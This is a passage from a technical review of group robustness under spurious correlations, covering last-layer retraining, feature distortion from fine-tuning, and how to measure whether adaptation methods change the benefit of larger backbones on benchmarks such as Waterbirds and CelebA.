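The 7.9% for the plain ResNet-50 probe is suspect. Zhu and colleagues start every head from the zero-shot classifier, which had a WGA of 54.2% on Waterbirds, and keep the version with the highest WGA on validation data. A probe chosen this way should not end up so far below its starting point. The other methods' advantage on that backbone may therefore be overstated. Differences of a point or two between the robust methods also mean little. For example, the smallest MetaShift test group has 65 cats, so misclassifying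 one more cat lowers the group's accuracy by about 1.5 points.

On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, PPA had an average accuracy of 94.6%, compared with 97.6% for a plain probe. It also depends on text features that describe the classes well, which CLIP may lack for material such as medical scans. PPA trains without group labels but still uses them on validation data to choose its settings.

### Larger backbones with frozen features

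In the table, plain probes' WGA on Waterbirds rises from 7.9% with the smaller backbone to 65.9% with the larger one. The gain may not come from size alone, because the two backbones also differ in architecture, and the 7.9% figure is suspicious. Zhu and colleagues also tested three CLIP models in between.

| CLIP backbone | Zero-shot | Linear probe, ERM | Linear probe, PPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54.2% | 7.9% | 84.3% |
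| ResNet-101 | 33.6% | 62.9% | 83.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.0% | 56.8% | 83.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.0% | 66.5% | 84.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | 26.5% | 65.9% | 87.2% |

Moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, a much larger network of the same type, barely changed the plain probe's WGA, raised PPA's by 2.8 points and lowered zero-shot WGA by 7.5 points. On the same two backbones, full fine-tuning with AdamW gained 13.3 points in the experiments of Kumar, Shen and colleagues. The two studies fitted their models differently, and their probe results on ViT-B/16 differed by 6 points. The results suggest that the benefit of a larger backbone depends on the adaptation method, but establishing this would require a study that runs every method on every size under the same conditions.

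## Finding out whether the features or the classifier is at fault

A fully fine-tuned model can have low worst-group accuracy (WGA) for two reasons. Fine-tuning may have removed the core features from the backbone, or the backbone may still contain them while the head gives too much weight to the cue. Fixing lost features requires training the backbone differently, but fixing a bad head requires only a new linear classifier, which takes minutes to fit.

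### How to run the test

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fit a new head to a fine-tuned backbone on group-balanced data, a form of last-layer retraining they call deep feature reweighting (DFR). With one added comparison, DFR shows whether the features or the classifier is at fault.

1. Set aside examples that the backbone will not see in training, with the same number from every group. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues take them from the validation set. Its smallest groups have 133 images each, so the balanced set has 532.
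2. Fine-tune the backbone as usual, freeze it, and compute the features of the held-out examples.
3. Discard the old head and fit a new one to those features.
4. Compare the WGA of the old and new heads on the test set.
5. Fit another head, on the same examples and in the same way, to the features of the untouched pretrained backbone.

If the new head does much better than the old one, the fine-tuned backbone still has the core features and the old head was at fault. If the new head does badly but the head on the pretrained backbone does well, fine-tuning damaged the features. If both do badly, the pretrained backbone probably lacked the features and fine-tuning did not add them.

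A poorly fitted head can lower WGA just as missing features can, so the third step needs care. A head on a ResNet-50's 2,048 features can easily overfit 532 images. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore penalize the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to zero. They choose the strength of the penalty on half of the validation data, then fit ten heads on random balanced subsets and average them. The penalty raised WGA on Waterbirds from 87.7% to 92.9%. On CelebA, averaging three fits instead of using one raised it from about 85% to 88.6%.

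The new head also works better when it is fitted to examples the backbone has not seen. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted it to a balanced subset of the training images, WGA on CelebA was 80.7%, compared with 88.3% when they used held-out images. WGA rose to 89.0% when they left the minority groups out of fine-tuning and used them only for the head. A backbone that has already fitted the rare training images probably makes them look easier to classify than new ones.

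### What a new head recovers

Kirichenko and colleagues also checked whether a fine-tuned network could recognize birds with the background removed. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested it on the usual images and on the same birds on a plain gray background.

| Fine-tuning data | WGA, usual backgrounds | WGA, gray background |
|---|---|---|
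| Background matches the bird in 50% of images | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on gray only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network that had never seen a counterexample recognized birds on a gray background almost as well as the one trained on balanced data, so its 38.4% on the usual images came from the influence of the background, not from an inability to recognize the bird. However, the network in the last row still lost 20 points on the usual images, even though it had no chance to learn a link between background and label. Unfamiliar clutter can evidently lower WGA even when a network hasn't learned a shortcut.

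Refitting the head gave the following results. The last column shows the share of worst-group errors that disappeared. CivilComments uses the sixteen-group scoring here.

| Benchmark | WGA, old head | WGA, new head | Average accuracy, old to new | Worst-group errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% to 94.2% | 72% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% to 91.3% | 78% |
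| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% to 87.2% | 33% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% to 82.1% | 26% |

The old head accounted for most of the worst-group errors on the image benchmarks, but most of the errors on the text benchmarks remained with the new head. These errors don't necessarily come from damaged features, since BERT's average accuracy on MultiNLI is only about 82% with either head and some of the sentence pairs are hard for it.

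The old head's WGA was a poor guide to the quality of the features. One Waterbirds network trained with a stronger weight penalty had a WGA of 24.1%, but a new head on the same backbone reached 88.0%. Choosing between saved versions of a network by their original WGA would have ruled this one out. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore fits a new head to each saved version and ranks the versions by WGA after refitting. Together with a new way of training the backbone, this gave an average WGA of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels.

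Methods designed for group robustness also seem to work mainly by improving the head. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) compared ERM with group DRO, which minimizes the worst group's loss. On Waterbirds, group DRO had a WGA of 90.7% and ERM had 68.9%. With new heads, group DRO had 89.9% and ERM had 91.1%.

### What fine-tuning adds to the pretrained features

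Kirichenko and colleagues varied whether a ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet and whether it was fine-tuned on the target data. For each configuration, they fitted a new head to group-balanced validation data.

| Pretrained on ImageNet | Trained on the target data | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Yes | No | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| No | Yes | 53.9% | 85.0% |

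The best result on each benchmark needed both pretraining and target data. Pretraining mattered far more on Waterbirds, which has few training images. CelebA has about 163,000, enough for a network to learn good features of hair color from scratch, and the target data mattered more there.

With stronger pretraining, fine-tuning on Waterbirds can add almost nothing. Izmailov and colleagues tested a ConvNeXt Large pretrained on the full ImageNet collection and got 94.0% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it. Many of the bird species in Waterbirds are classes in that collection. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of how well a method learns features.

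MultiNLI is close to the opposite extreme. Izmailov and colleagues fitted new heads to four language models before and after fine-tuning. DeBERTa is a newer relative of BERT.

| Backbone | WGA, untouched | WGA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 37.4% | 73.8% |
| BERT Large | 34.4% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa Base | 58.5% | 82.3% |
| DeBERTa Large | 61.8% | 84.8% |

Random guessing would give about 33%, so a linear head can extract very little about contradiction from BERT without fine-tuning. The larger BERT did 3.0 points worse than the smaller one before fine-tuning and 2.8 points better after it. The larger DeBERTa did better in both cases, by 3.3 and 2.5 points. Izmailov and colleagues give no error bars, so the reversal for BERT may be noise.

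They also tried to predict which backbones would do well by fine-tuning 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each on satellite images and chest X-rays. After the heads were refit, WGA rose roughly linearly with average accuracy on every dataset except the X-rays. The relation was much weaker before refitting, when many networks had a WGA of around 20% on Waterbirds regardless of their average accuracy. Average accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to choose a backbone only if the head will be refit.

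The highest score came from a ConvNeXt Large pretrained on the full ImageNet collection and then on its standard 1,000 classes. After full fine-tuning on Waterbirds, its WGA was 88.9% with the head learned in fine-tuning and 97.2% with a refitted one. Refitting the head removed about three quarters of the worst-group errors, about the same share as for the ResNet-50. Better pretraining left fewer errors, but most of them came from the head in both networks.

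### How far this counts against feature distortion

In these comparisons, a new head did better on a fine-tuned backbone than on an untouched one, by 4 points on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50, 15 on CelebA and 23 to 42 on MultiNLI. If full fine-tuning lowered WGA by destroying the core features, which is a strong version of the distortion claim, the new head should have done worse. Longer fine-tuning did no visible harm either. Izmailov and colleagues found that WGA after refitting was close to its best within five passes through the data and then stayed about level.

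This is consistent with both the distortion theorem and the earlier finding that new heads did worse on later snapshots of a fine-tuned CLIP model. The theorem concerns directions missing from the training data, and the CLIP test images came from a shifted distribution, whereas the rare groups in these benchmarks usually appear in training, even if only a few times.

A head can also be bad when the backbone is not fine-tuned. In the studies of frozen features, ordinary probes on an ImageNet ResNet-50 had a WGA of only 60% to 70%. A head fitted to balanced data reached 88.7% on the same kind of backbone. The studies differ in other details, but a gap of about 20 points or more suggests that imbalanced data produce a bad head whether or not the backbone is fine-tuned.

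The main objection to this argument is that it depends on group-balanced data. A practitioner without such data must use the old head, whose WGA may be 74.9% however good the features are. Refitting the head shows that the core feature is still recoverable, but not that ordinary training would use it. Fine-tuning could preserve the core feature and still make the cue easier to use, for instance by making the cue account for more of the variance in the features.

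There is some evidence that fine-tuning can strengthen a cue. Izmailov and colleagues fitted heads to predict the cue instead of the label. On MultiNLI, fine-tuning BERT Base raised the worst-group accuracy of these heads from 69.9% to 83.6%, so information about negation words had become more accessible in the features. On CelebA, however, gender became harder to predict for many of the networks, and on Waterbirds fine-tuning had no consistent effect on how well the heads predicted the background.

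DFR's results are also partly due to the balanced data. When Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a whole ImageNet ResNet-50 on only the balanced validation images, it reached a WGA of 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, within 4 points of DFR on both.

Balanced data don't exist for some tasks. In the chest X-ray task, the label is a collapsed lung and the cue is a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat it. Izmailov and colleagues had no images of healthy patients with a drain, so they fitted the new head to all the validation data without balancing. The worse of the two AUC scores, which measure how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, rose only from 68.8% to 71.6%. This small gain is weak evidence about the features, because the head could not learn to ignore the drain from these data.

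### Features that a linear head cannot separate

A refit can also do poorly because the network has the core features but mixes them with the cue just before the head. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) traced this mixing to average pooling. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet produces a grid of values for each feature, one value per region of the image, and pooling replaces each grid with its average.

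Researchers trained a network on dominoes images, each of which combines a photograph with a digit that serves as the cue. They then replaced either the photograph or the digit and measured how much the output changed. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the change with the old head and 81.6% with a new one. Within a grid, most single locations responded almost entirely to either the photograph or the digit, but their averages responded to both.

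To fix this, Chew and Wang replace the average with a trained attention layer, which can give each location a different weight. They train this layer and the new head together on the balanced data. This raised the photograph's share of the change to 95.2%, close to the 95.6% of a network trained without the cue. On six benchmarks, accuracy on the groups where the cue misleads was 1.2 to 4.0 points higher than with DFR. The method made little difference on colored digits, where the cue and the core feature occupy the same pixels.

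The backbones in those six comparisons started from random weights, so the amount of mixing may differ in pretrained networks. Still, the result shows that a low WGA after refitting does not prove that fine-tuning erased anything.

### When fine-tuning does harm the features

*Freeze then Train* (Ye et al.) describes a case where the features are at fault. In this case, the core feature is a noisier predictor of the training labels than the spurious cue ($\eta_{\mathrm{core}} > \eta_{\mathrm{spu}}$ in the paper's linear model).

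A network with a single feature shows why a new head can't repair this. The feature mixes the core signal $c$ and the cue $s$, with $\alpha$ the core feature's share from the earlier analysis of this model:

$$z = \alpha c + (1-\alpha)s.$$

The new head can only multiply $z$ by a number, so amplifying the core signal also amplifies the cue, which is pure noise at test time. If $c$ has variance 1, the best head leaves this fraction of the core signal unexplained:

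$$\frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\eta_{\mathrm{spu}}^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\,\eta_{\mathrm{spu}}^2}.$$

With $\eta_{\mathrm{core}}^2 = 0.1$ and $\eta_{\mathrm{spu}}^2 = 0.3$, $\alpha$ is 0.75 and the fraction is about 3%. With the two noise levels swapped, $\alpha$ is 0.25 and the fraction is 47%. A real backbone has many features, some of which may stay unmixed, so the damage should be smaller.

Ye and colleagues tested the condition on photographs joined to digits, using a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They varied how often the photograph and the digit each disagreed with the label, from 0% to 20% of the training examples, which gave 25 combinations. For each combination, they fitted new heads to both the original and the fine-tuned backbone. Fine-tuning improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points when the digit disagreed with the label more often than the photograph did, and lowered it by up to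 12 points when the photograph disagreed more often.

On Waterbirds, where the background is misleading in 5% of images, fine-tuning became harmful once 6% of the labels were wrong. The CelebA results fit the theory less well. Ye and colleagues removed some of the data so that gender was misleading in 6% of cases, then flipped up to 10% of the labels. The benefit of fine-tuning shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5 but never became negative.

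Their remedy freezes the highest-variance directions of the pretrained features, so the labels cannot change them, and fine-tunes a second copy of the backbone to supply the rest. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels wrong, this gave 92.4%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. With no labels flipped, it gave 94.5%, compared with 95.0%. These scores are higher than the other Waterbirds results partly because Ye and colleagues use two groups, land and water, instead of four. Using only the frozen directions gave 93.1% at the highest noise level, so most of the protection seems to come from leaving good features unchanged. Unreliable labels are therefore a particular reason to also test the backbone without fine-tuning.

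### Retraining with few or no group labels

DFR needs far fewer group labels than group DRO, but it still needs some. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) tests balancing the held-out data by class instead of by group. It also proposes SELF, which updates the old head using held-out examples on which the final network and an earlier snapshot of it disagree. These examples are more likely to belong to rare groups. SELF needs class labels only for these examples, sometimes as few as 20, but it still uses group labels to choose its settings.

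| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with balanced classes | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| New head, balanced classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| New head, balanced groups | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

The 92.6% on Waterbirds is less impressive than it looks, because the validation set already has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds for each kind of bird, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. On CelebA, where the validation set has 2,874 blond women and 182 blond men, class balancing fell 13 points short of group balancing.

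The same paper reported a more surprising gain, which it called a "free lunch". Fine-tuning on one part of the training data and fitting a class-balanced head on the rest raised WGA by up to 17 points over class-balanced fine-tuning on all of it. Both parts had the same group imbalance, so the source of the improvement was unclear.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, largely explain why refitting the last layer helps. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for fine-tuning and for refitting, while keeping the amount of data in each stage constant. Refitting gave a significant gain only when its data were better balanced than the fine-tuning data.

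The "free lunch" arose largely because the fine-tuned networks used for comparison were unusually poor. The earlier experiments had balanced the classes by upsampling, which can make WGA collapse on CelebA and CivilComments. Hill and colleagues found that a class-balanced head could restore such networks to about the level of the best class-balanced fine-tuning. The collapse therefore seems to come mostly from the head, with the backbone still usable.

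So if WGA stays low after a refit on imbalanced data, the test can't show whether the features or the classifier is at fault. But exactly equal groups aren't always best. On MultiNLI, WGA fell slightly as the groups approached equal size.

Methods without group labels in the held-out data can still improve its balance indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), one of the methods that Hill and colleagues analyze, gives each held-out example a weight

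$$\omega_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i},$$

where $\beta_{y_i}$ is one over the number of examples in the same class, $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the fine-tuned network gives to the correct label, and $\gamma$ is a setting to tune. With $\gamma = 5$, an example with a probability of 0.1 counts about 55 times as much as one in the same class with a probability of 0.9. If rare groups have lower probabilities, AFR gives them more weight. Mislabeled examples have low probabilities too, so it could also amplify label noise.

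Choosing $\gamma$ usually takes some group labels. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) avoids them by applying a fixed perturbation to each training input after the network is fully trained. Examples that contradict the cue change their predicted class far more often, presumably because the network has fitted them one by one. Rebalancing the training data with the examples found this way raised WGA on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) also works without group labels. It changes the head only along a few directions, which it selects using the network's probabilities for the correct labels.

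## Testing whether the method changes the benefit of scale

Suppose a backbone comes in a small size $S$ and a large size $L$, and let $W_m(s)$ be the worst-group accuracy (WGA) after method $m$ adapts size $s$. The quantity at issue is the gain from size under one method minus the same gain under another. For full fine-tuning (FT) and linear probing (LP), it is

$$\Delta = \left[W_{\mathrm{FT}}(L) - W_{\mathrm{FT}}(S)\right] - \left[W_{\mathrm{LP}}(L) - W_{\mathrm{LP}}(S)\right].$$

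Statisticians call this an interaction. A positive $\Delta$ means that FT gains more than LP from the larger backbone, but FT may still have the lower WGA. For example, if FT's WGA rises from 60% to 80% and LP's from 80% to 90%, $\Delta$ is +10 points, but LP has the higher WGA at both sizes. $\Delta$ also equals FT's lead over LP at the large size minus its lead at the small size, so it matters to anyone who compares methods on a small backbone and then deploys a large one.

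Results from frozen DINOv2 models show how much such a difference can vary. Rammohan and colleagues fitted an ordinary probe and a head trained on group-balanced data to the same backbones. Neither procedure changes the backbone, so this doesn't test fine-tuning, but the difference is calculated the same way. The table gives the gain in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, from ViT-S to ViT-G.

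| Test | Ordinary probe | Group-balanced head | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 20.1 | 6.0 | 14.1 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 6.0 | 15.0 | –9.0 |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 27.4 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| MetaShift, cat or dog | 20.8 | 19.7 | 1.1 |
| MetaShift, eight animals (worst class) | 12.7 | 4.6 | 8.1 |

Even the sign of $\Delta$ depends on the benchmark. On Waterbirds, the group-balanced head already reached 90.4% worst-group accuracy with ViT-S, so it could gain at most 9.6 points. The methods differ much less in the share of worst-group errors that the larger backbone removed, which was 74% with the ordinary probe and about 62% with the balanced head. The method that gains more points can also remove a smaller share of its errors. For example, going from 50% to 70% gains 20 points and removes 40% of the errors, while going from 90% to 95% gains only 5 points but removes half.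 A study of $\Delta$ should therefore report all four worst-group accuracies.

### Why separate papers cannot supply it

Taking the FT gain from one paper and the LP gain from another does not give a clear value of $\Delta$. The worst-group accuracy of Mehta and colleagues' probes rose 5.9 points, from 61.2% with ResNet-18 to 67.1% with ResNet-152. For the same two networks under FT, Pham and colleagues report the ambiguous 18.39% fall in worst-group error. $\Delta$ is about 12.5 points if that figure is in percentage points, and about 5.2 points if it is a relative reduction from an error of 60.5%.

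Even apart from the ambiguity, neither number is trustworthy, because some protocol choices affect WGA differently at different model sizes. A loss that was equal at every size would cancel in the subtraction. Mehta and colleagues tuned each backbone separately, but Pham and colleagues used shared settings. If those settings suited ResNet-152 better than ResNet-18, the FT gain is too high.

Comparing Kumar, Shen and colleagues' FT runs on CLIP with Zhu and colleagues' plain probes has the same problem. The comparison gives a $\Delta$ of almost 14 points if FT uses AdamW, but only about 3 if FT uses SGD.

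### The closest experiment on rare groups

LaBonte and colleagues came closest to measuring $\Delta$ with WGA. They compared training only the head to training every weight in five ImageNet ResNets, from ResNet-18 (11.2 million parameters) to ResNet-152 (58.1 million), with and without class balancing. Balancing made WGA rise more steeply with model size under both methods on Waterbirds, but not on CelebA.

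This is fairly good evidence that the benefit of size on Waterbirds isn't confined to one method. It doesn't provide an estimate of $\Delta$, because both methods can improve with size while their gains differ by several points. LaBonte and colleagues plot the WGAs without listing them, and they designed the comparison to show the effect of class balancing rather than to compare the two methods' gains.

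The two methods also had different training settings. LaBonte and colleagues trained the probes using SGD at a learning rate of 0.001 for 20 passes through the data. For FT on Waterbirds, they used AdamW and 100 passes. They did not tune the probes' learning rate or number of passes, and they ran three seeds. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 produce 512 features, while the three larger networks produce 2,048. Training for 20 passes at one learning rate may therefore bring some heads closer to their best fit than others, which would look like an effect of model size.

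For ConvNeXt-V2, a newer family, one of the two gains needed to compute $\Delta$ is available in numbers. Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, a thesis based partly on the same experiments, reports that fully fine-tuned networks using the mixture method of class balancing rose from 69.2% at 3.4 million parameters to 81.1% at 88 million on Waterbirds, a gain of 11.9 points. Finding the other gain requires only fitting linear probes on the same frozen networks, which takes little compute. For DINOv2, the probes gained 20.1 points, but the matching FT runs are missing.

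### How false interactions arise

Several other studies vary both the adaptation method and the backbone, but most don't measure WGA. They are most useful here for showing how a comparison can produce a $\Delta$ that isn't caused by the method.

In *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained DINOv3 models of three sizes to mark the altered pixels in manipulated photographs. They compared FT with LoRA, training on either a large mixture of datasets or a single dataset of 5,123 images. The table gives the average pixel-level F1 score in percent, with LoRA at rank 64.

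| Training data | Method | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L | Gain, S to L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | LoRA | 71.2 | 78.0 | 83.7 | 12.5 |
| | FT | 63.0 | 72.6 | 82.6 | 19.6 |
| Single dataset | LoRA | 50.2 | 61.3 | 77.4 | 27.2 |
| | FT | 22.1 | 11.0 | 68.1 | 46.0 |

FT gained more from size than LoRA did, by 7.1 points with the mixture and 18.8 with the single dataset. Yu and colleagues attribute LoRA's lead to its preserving the pretrained features. But both methods used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, 30 times the starting rate LaBonte and colleagues used for FT. The batches were also larger, which usually allows a higher rate, but the same rate probably doesn't suit FT and LoRA equally well. FT's collapse in the two smaller models could be due to poor tuning, in which case a lower rate would remove most of the 18.8-point difference.

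Yu and colleagues also chose each model's checkpoint by its score on the test sets, which favors runs whose scores fluctuate a lot, and they report no repeated runs. Repeats would have been valuable because, on the single dataset, LoRA with ViT-B scored 35.0 at rank 32 and 61.3 at rank 64, while with ViT-L the two ranks were within half a point of each other.

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, measured how much an untuned learning rate can matter. They trained a text encoder with 400 million parameters to flag unsafe prompts, using 15 seeds per method. At conventional rates, FT led LoRA by 2.06 points of balanced accuracy. They then tried six rates for each method on validation data, and a quarter of the conventional rate was best for both. At those rates, LoRA led by 0.37 points, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.75. The interval lay well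 within the 2-point margin they had set in advance, so they counted the methods as equivalent.

That experiment used only one model size. If a study with two sizes used the conventional learning rates on the small model and the tuned ones on the large model, FT's lead would appear to shrink by 2.4 points as the backbone grew. The learning rate must therefore be tuned for each method at every model size.

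Changing the model family can have a similar effect. In *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with FT on accuracy for the worst-served demographic group, using five seeds. LoRA did worse than FT on this measure when they trained ViT-Base to classify people's ages from photographs, but the difference disappeared with the larger Swin-v2-Large. They suggest that a stronger pretrained model removes LoRA's disadvantage, but Swin is a different architecture, so the change may have had little to do with size. Their language results also suggest this possibility. On hate speech about religion, the method that looked fairer could change between Llama-2 and Mistral, which both have 7 billion parameters.

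A single seed can make the effect of the fine-tuning method appear to depend on model size. In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers*, Zimmerman, Bobe and colleagues (2026) adapted DINOv3 to find man-made objects in sonar images of the seabed. Their first runs, with one seed each, suggested that LoRA matches FT only if the backbone is large enough. This pattern disappeared with three seeds. FT's lead in the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was –0.001 ± 0.151 for ViT-S and 0.018 ± 0.060 for ViT-L. The apparent trend had come from one seed with an unusually low LoRA result on ViT-S.

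The replication removes the evidence for an interaction without showing that there is none. The two leads differ by 0.019, and if their errors are unrelated, the uncertainty on that difference is

$$\sqrt{0.151^2 + 0.060^2} \approx 0.16.$$

These data are consistent with a true $\Delta$ of 0.1 in either direction. A difference of that size would matter a great deal in practice, since the adapted models scored between about 0.6 and 0.7.

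*When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024) is the largest comparison of this kind. It varied model size and the amounts of pretraining and fine-tuning data for language models fine-tuned with FT, LoRA and prompt tuning on translation and summarization. The best method depended on the task and the amount of fine-tuning data, so a $\Delta$ measured on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Model size mattered more than the amount of pretraining data, the reverse of the usual pattern on Waterbirds. The paper measured only the overall quality of generated text, so we can't tell from its results what happens to rare groups.

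### How much noise to expect

If a group has $n$ test images and a model's true accuracy on it is $p$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The smallest Waterbirds test groups have 642 images, so at 90% accuracy the standard error is 1.2 points. $\Delta$ combines four such measurements. If their errors are independent, the variances add, and the standard error doubles:

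$$1.96 \times \sqrt{4 \times \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{642}} \approx 0.046.$$

A measured $\Delta$ on Waterbirds therefore has a 95% margin of error of about 4.6 points, not counting variation between training runs. The table gives this margin for the smallest test group in each benchmark, calculated from the group sizes LaBonte and colleagues list.

| Benchmark | Smallest test group | Examples | Margin at 70% accuracy | Margin at 90% accuracy |
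|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds, on either background | 642 | ±7.1 | ±4.6 |
| CelebA | blond men | 180 | ±13.4 | ±8.8 |
| CivilComments | toxic, without identity | 6,455 | ±2.2 | ±1.5 |
| MultiNLI | entailment with negation | 886 | ±6.0 | ±4.0 |

On CelebA, even an interaction of eight points could be due to the choice of test images. CivilComments gives far more precise estimates, but its spurious correlation is weak.

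The independence assumption is usually pessimistic, because all four models classify the same images and tend to fail on the same difficult ones. Saving every prediction makes a better calculation possible. Let $c_i$ be 1 if a model classifies image $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. Then each image in the worst group contributes

$$d_i = \left(c_i^{\mathrm{FT},L} - c_i^{\mathrm{FT},S}\right) - \left(c_i^{\mathrm{LP},L} - c_i^{\mathrm{LP},S}\right),$$

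and $\Delta$ is the average of $d_i$. If $d_i$ is zero for 90% of the 642 images and +1 or –1 equally often for the rest, the margin falls from 4.6 points to 2.4. This works when the four models share the same worst group. When they don't, one can resample the test images many times and recompute all four WGAs each time.

Taking a minimum also introduces a small downward bias. If two groups of 642 examples both have a true accuracy of 90%, the expected minimum is about 89.3%, because chance will put one of them lower. The bias is largest when the groups' accuracies are close, as they tend to be for the better models, so WGA slightly understates the gain from a larger backbone.

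Selecting settings on the validation set is noisier than measuring accuracy on the test set. The smallest Waterbirds validation groups have 133 images, so one image changes accuracy by 0.75 points, and the standard error at 90% accuracy is 2.6 points. If nine settings were equally good and their errors were unrelated, the highest-scoring one would look almost four points better than it is. That overestimate doesn't carry over to the test set, but the choice between settings a few points apart is close to random, so FT and LP may end up with settings of different quality. Worst-class accuracy is less noisy because it pools both backgrounds, which gives the waterbird class 266 validation images and a standard error of 1.8 points at 90%.

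Variation between training runs comes on top of all this. If WGA has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across seeds and each of the four combinations has $n$ seeds, the smallest true $\Delta$ that a study would detect 80% of the time is roughly

$$(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sqrt{\frac{4\sigma^2}{n}} = \frac{5.6\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With $\sigma = 2$ points, that is 6.5 points for three seeds, 5.0 for five and 2.9 for fifteen. The three-seed figure is too low, because the formula assumes $\sigma$ is known. Alderete and colleagues did detect one interaction, between the adaptation method and the text the model learned to write. It was 2.73 points, barely above the 2.54-point minimum they could detect with 9 to 15 seeds per combination.

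Tuning can reduce this noise with less compute than extra seeds would need. In their experiment, LoRA's standard deviation across seeds fell from 1.99 points at the conventional rate to 0.65 at the tuned one. Matching that reduction by averaging over more seeds would have taken about nine times as many runs.

Using the same seeds for both methods and subtracting within each seed may help less than expected. Zimmerman and colleagues' intervals imply that the difference between FT and LoRA on ViT-S had a standard deviation of about 0.061. It would have been about 0.047 if the two methods' results had been unrelated, so matching the seeds apparently did not help, though three seeds are too few to say more. Matching did narrow the interval in another comparison in the same study, where training continued from an already adapted model.

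The informal research notes *the effects of scale on worst-group performance* (2022) report no consistent trend with model size in single runs across several ResNets and ViTs. After averaging over 11 seeds, pretrained ResNets showed a slight relationship between size and worst-group performance on Waterbirds and none on CelebA.

### A design that could settle it

1. Take at least four sizes from one model family with one pretraining dataset, and keep the patch size and image resolution the same.
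2. Run LP, FT, LP-FT and LoRA at every size, with the same training examples and the same class balancing.
3. Search the learning rate separately for each method at each size, with the same number of trials. If the best rate is at the edge of the range, widen the range. For LP, search the penalty in the same way.
4. Choose all settings and stopping points by worst-class accuracy, on examples reserved for that purpose.
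5. Train the chosen configurations again with ten or more new seeds, and publish every WGA and every test prediction.
6. Refit the head of every backbone on group-balanced data.
7. Decide before the final runs how large $\Delta$ would have to be to affect the choice of method.

With several sizes, one can fit a line for each method, $W_m = a_m + b_m \log_{10} N$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. The difference $b_{\mathrm{FT}} - b_{\mathrm{LP}}$ is then the value of $\Delta$ for a tenfold increase in size. Five evenly spaced sizes reduce the standard error by only about 11% compared with using just the two ends of the range. Their main benefit is that one unusual checkpoint can't determine the result by itself. Each size typically has a single published checkpoint, and adding fine-tuning seeds doesn't average out the random variation from pretraining. Some of that variation cancels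 in $\Delta$ because every method starts from the same checkpoint, but any part that affects only LP or only FT remains.

The matching of class balancing in step 2 is essential, because balancing only one method could create an interaction by itself.

Step 4 reserves data because reusing a validation set makes later choices less reliable. Zimmerman and colleagues used one validation set for three successive decisions and recommend setting aside part of the training data for selection instead.

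Refitting the heads would help explain any $\Delta$. If FT and LP gain differently from size with their ordinary heads but equally after the refit, the method mainly affects how the head uses the features. If the difference remains, larger backbones probably acquire different features under FT. This step matters because, in the DINOv2 results, changing only the head altered the gain from size by 14 points on Waterbirds.

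The threshold in step 7 is needed to conclude that the method doesn't change the benefit of scale. A noisy study can easily find no significant interaction even when one exists, so this conclusion requires the interval for $\Delta$ to lie entirely within a margin chosen beforehand. With a margin of 3 points, the Waterbirds test set has too much sampling error to support this conclusion unless the analysis compares predictions image by image.

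The cost is moderate for models of ordinary size. FT needs 72 search runs (four sizes, six learning rates and three seeds) and 40 final runs (ten seeds for each size). LaBonte and colleagues estimate that reproducing their whole study, which included many more settings, would cost less than $5,000 in cloud computing. Testing models with a billion parameters would cost considerably more.

### What could still mislead

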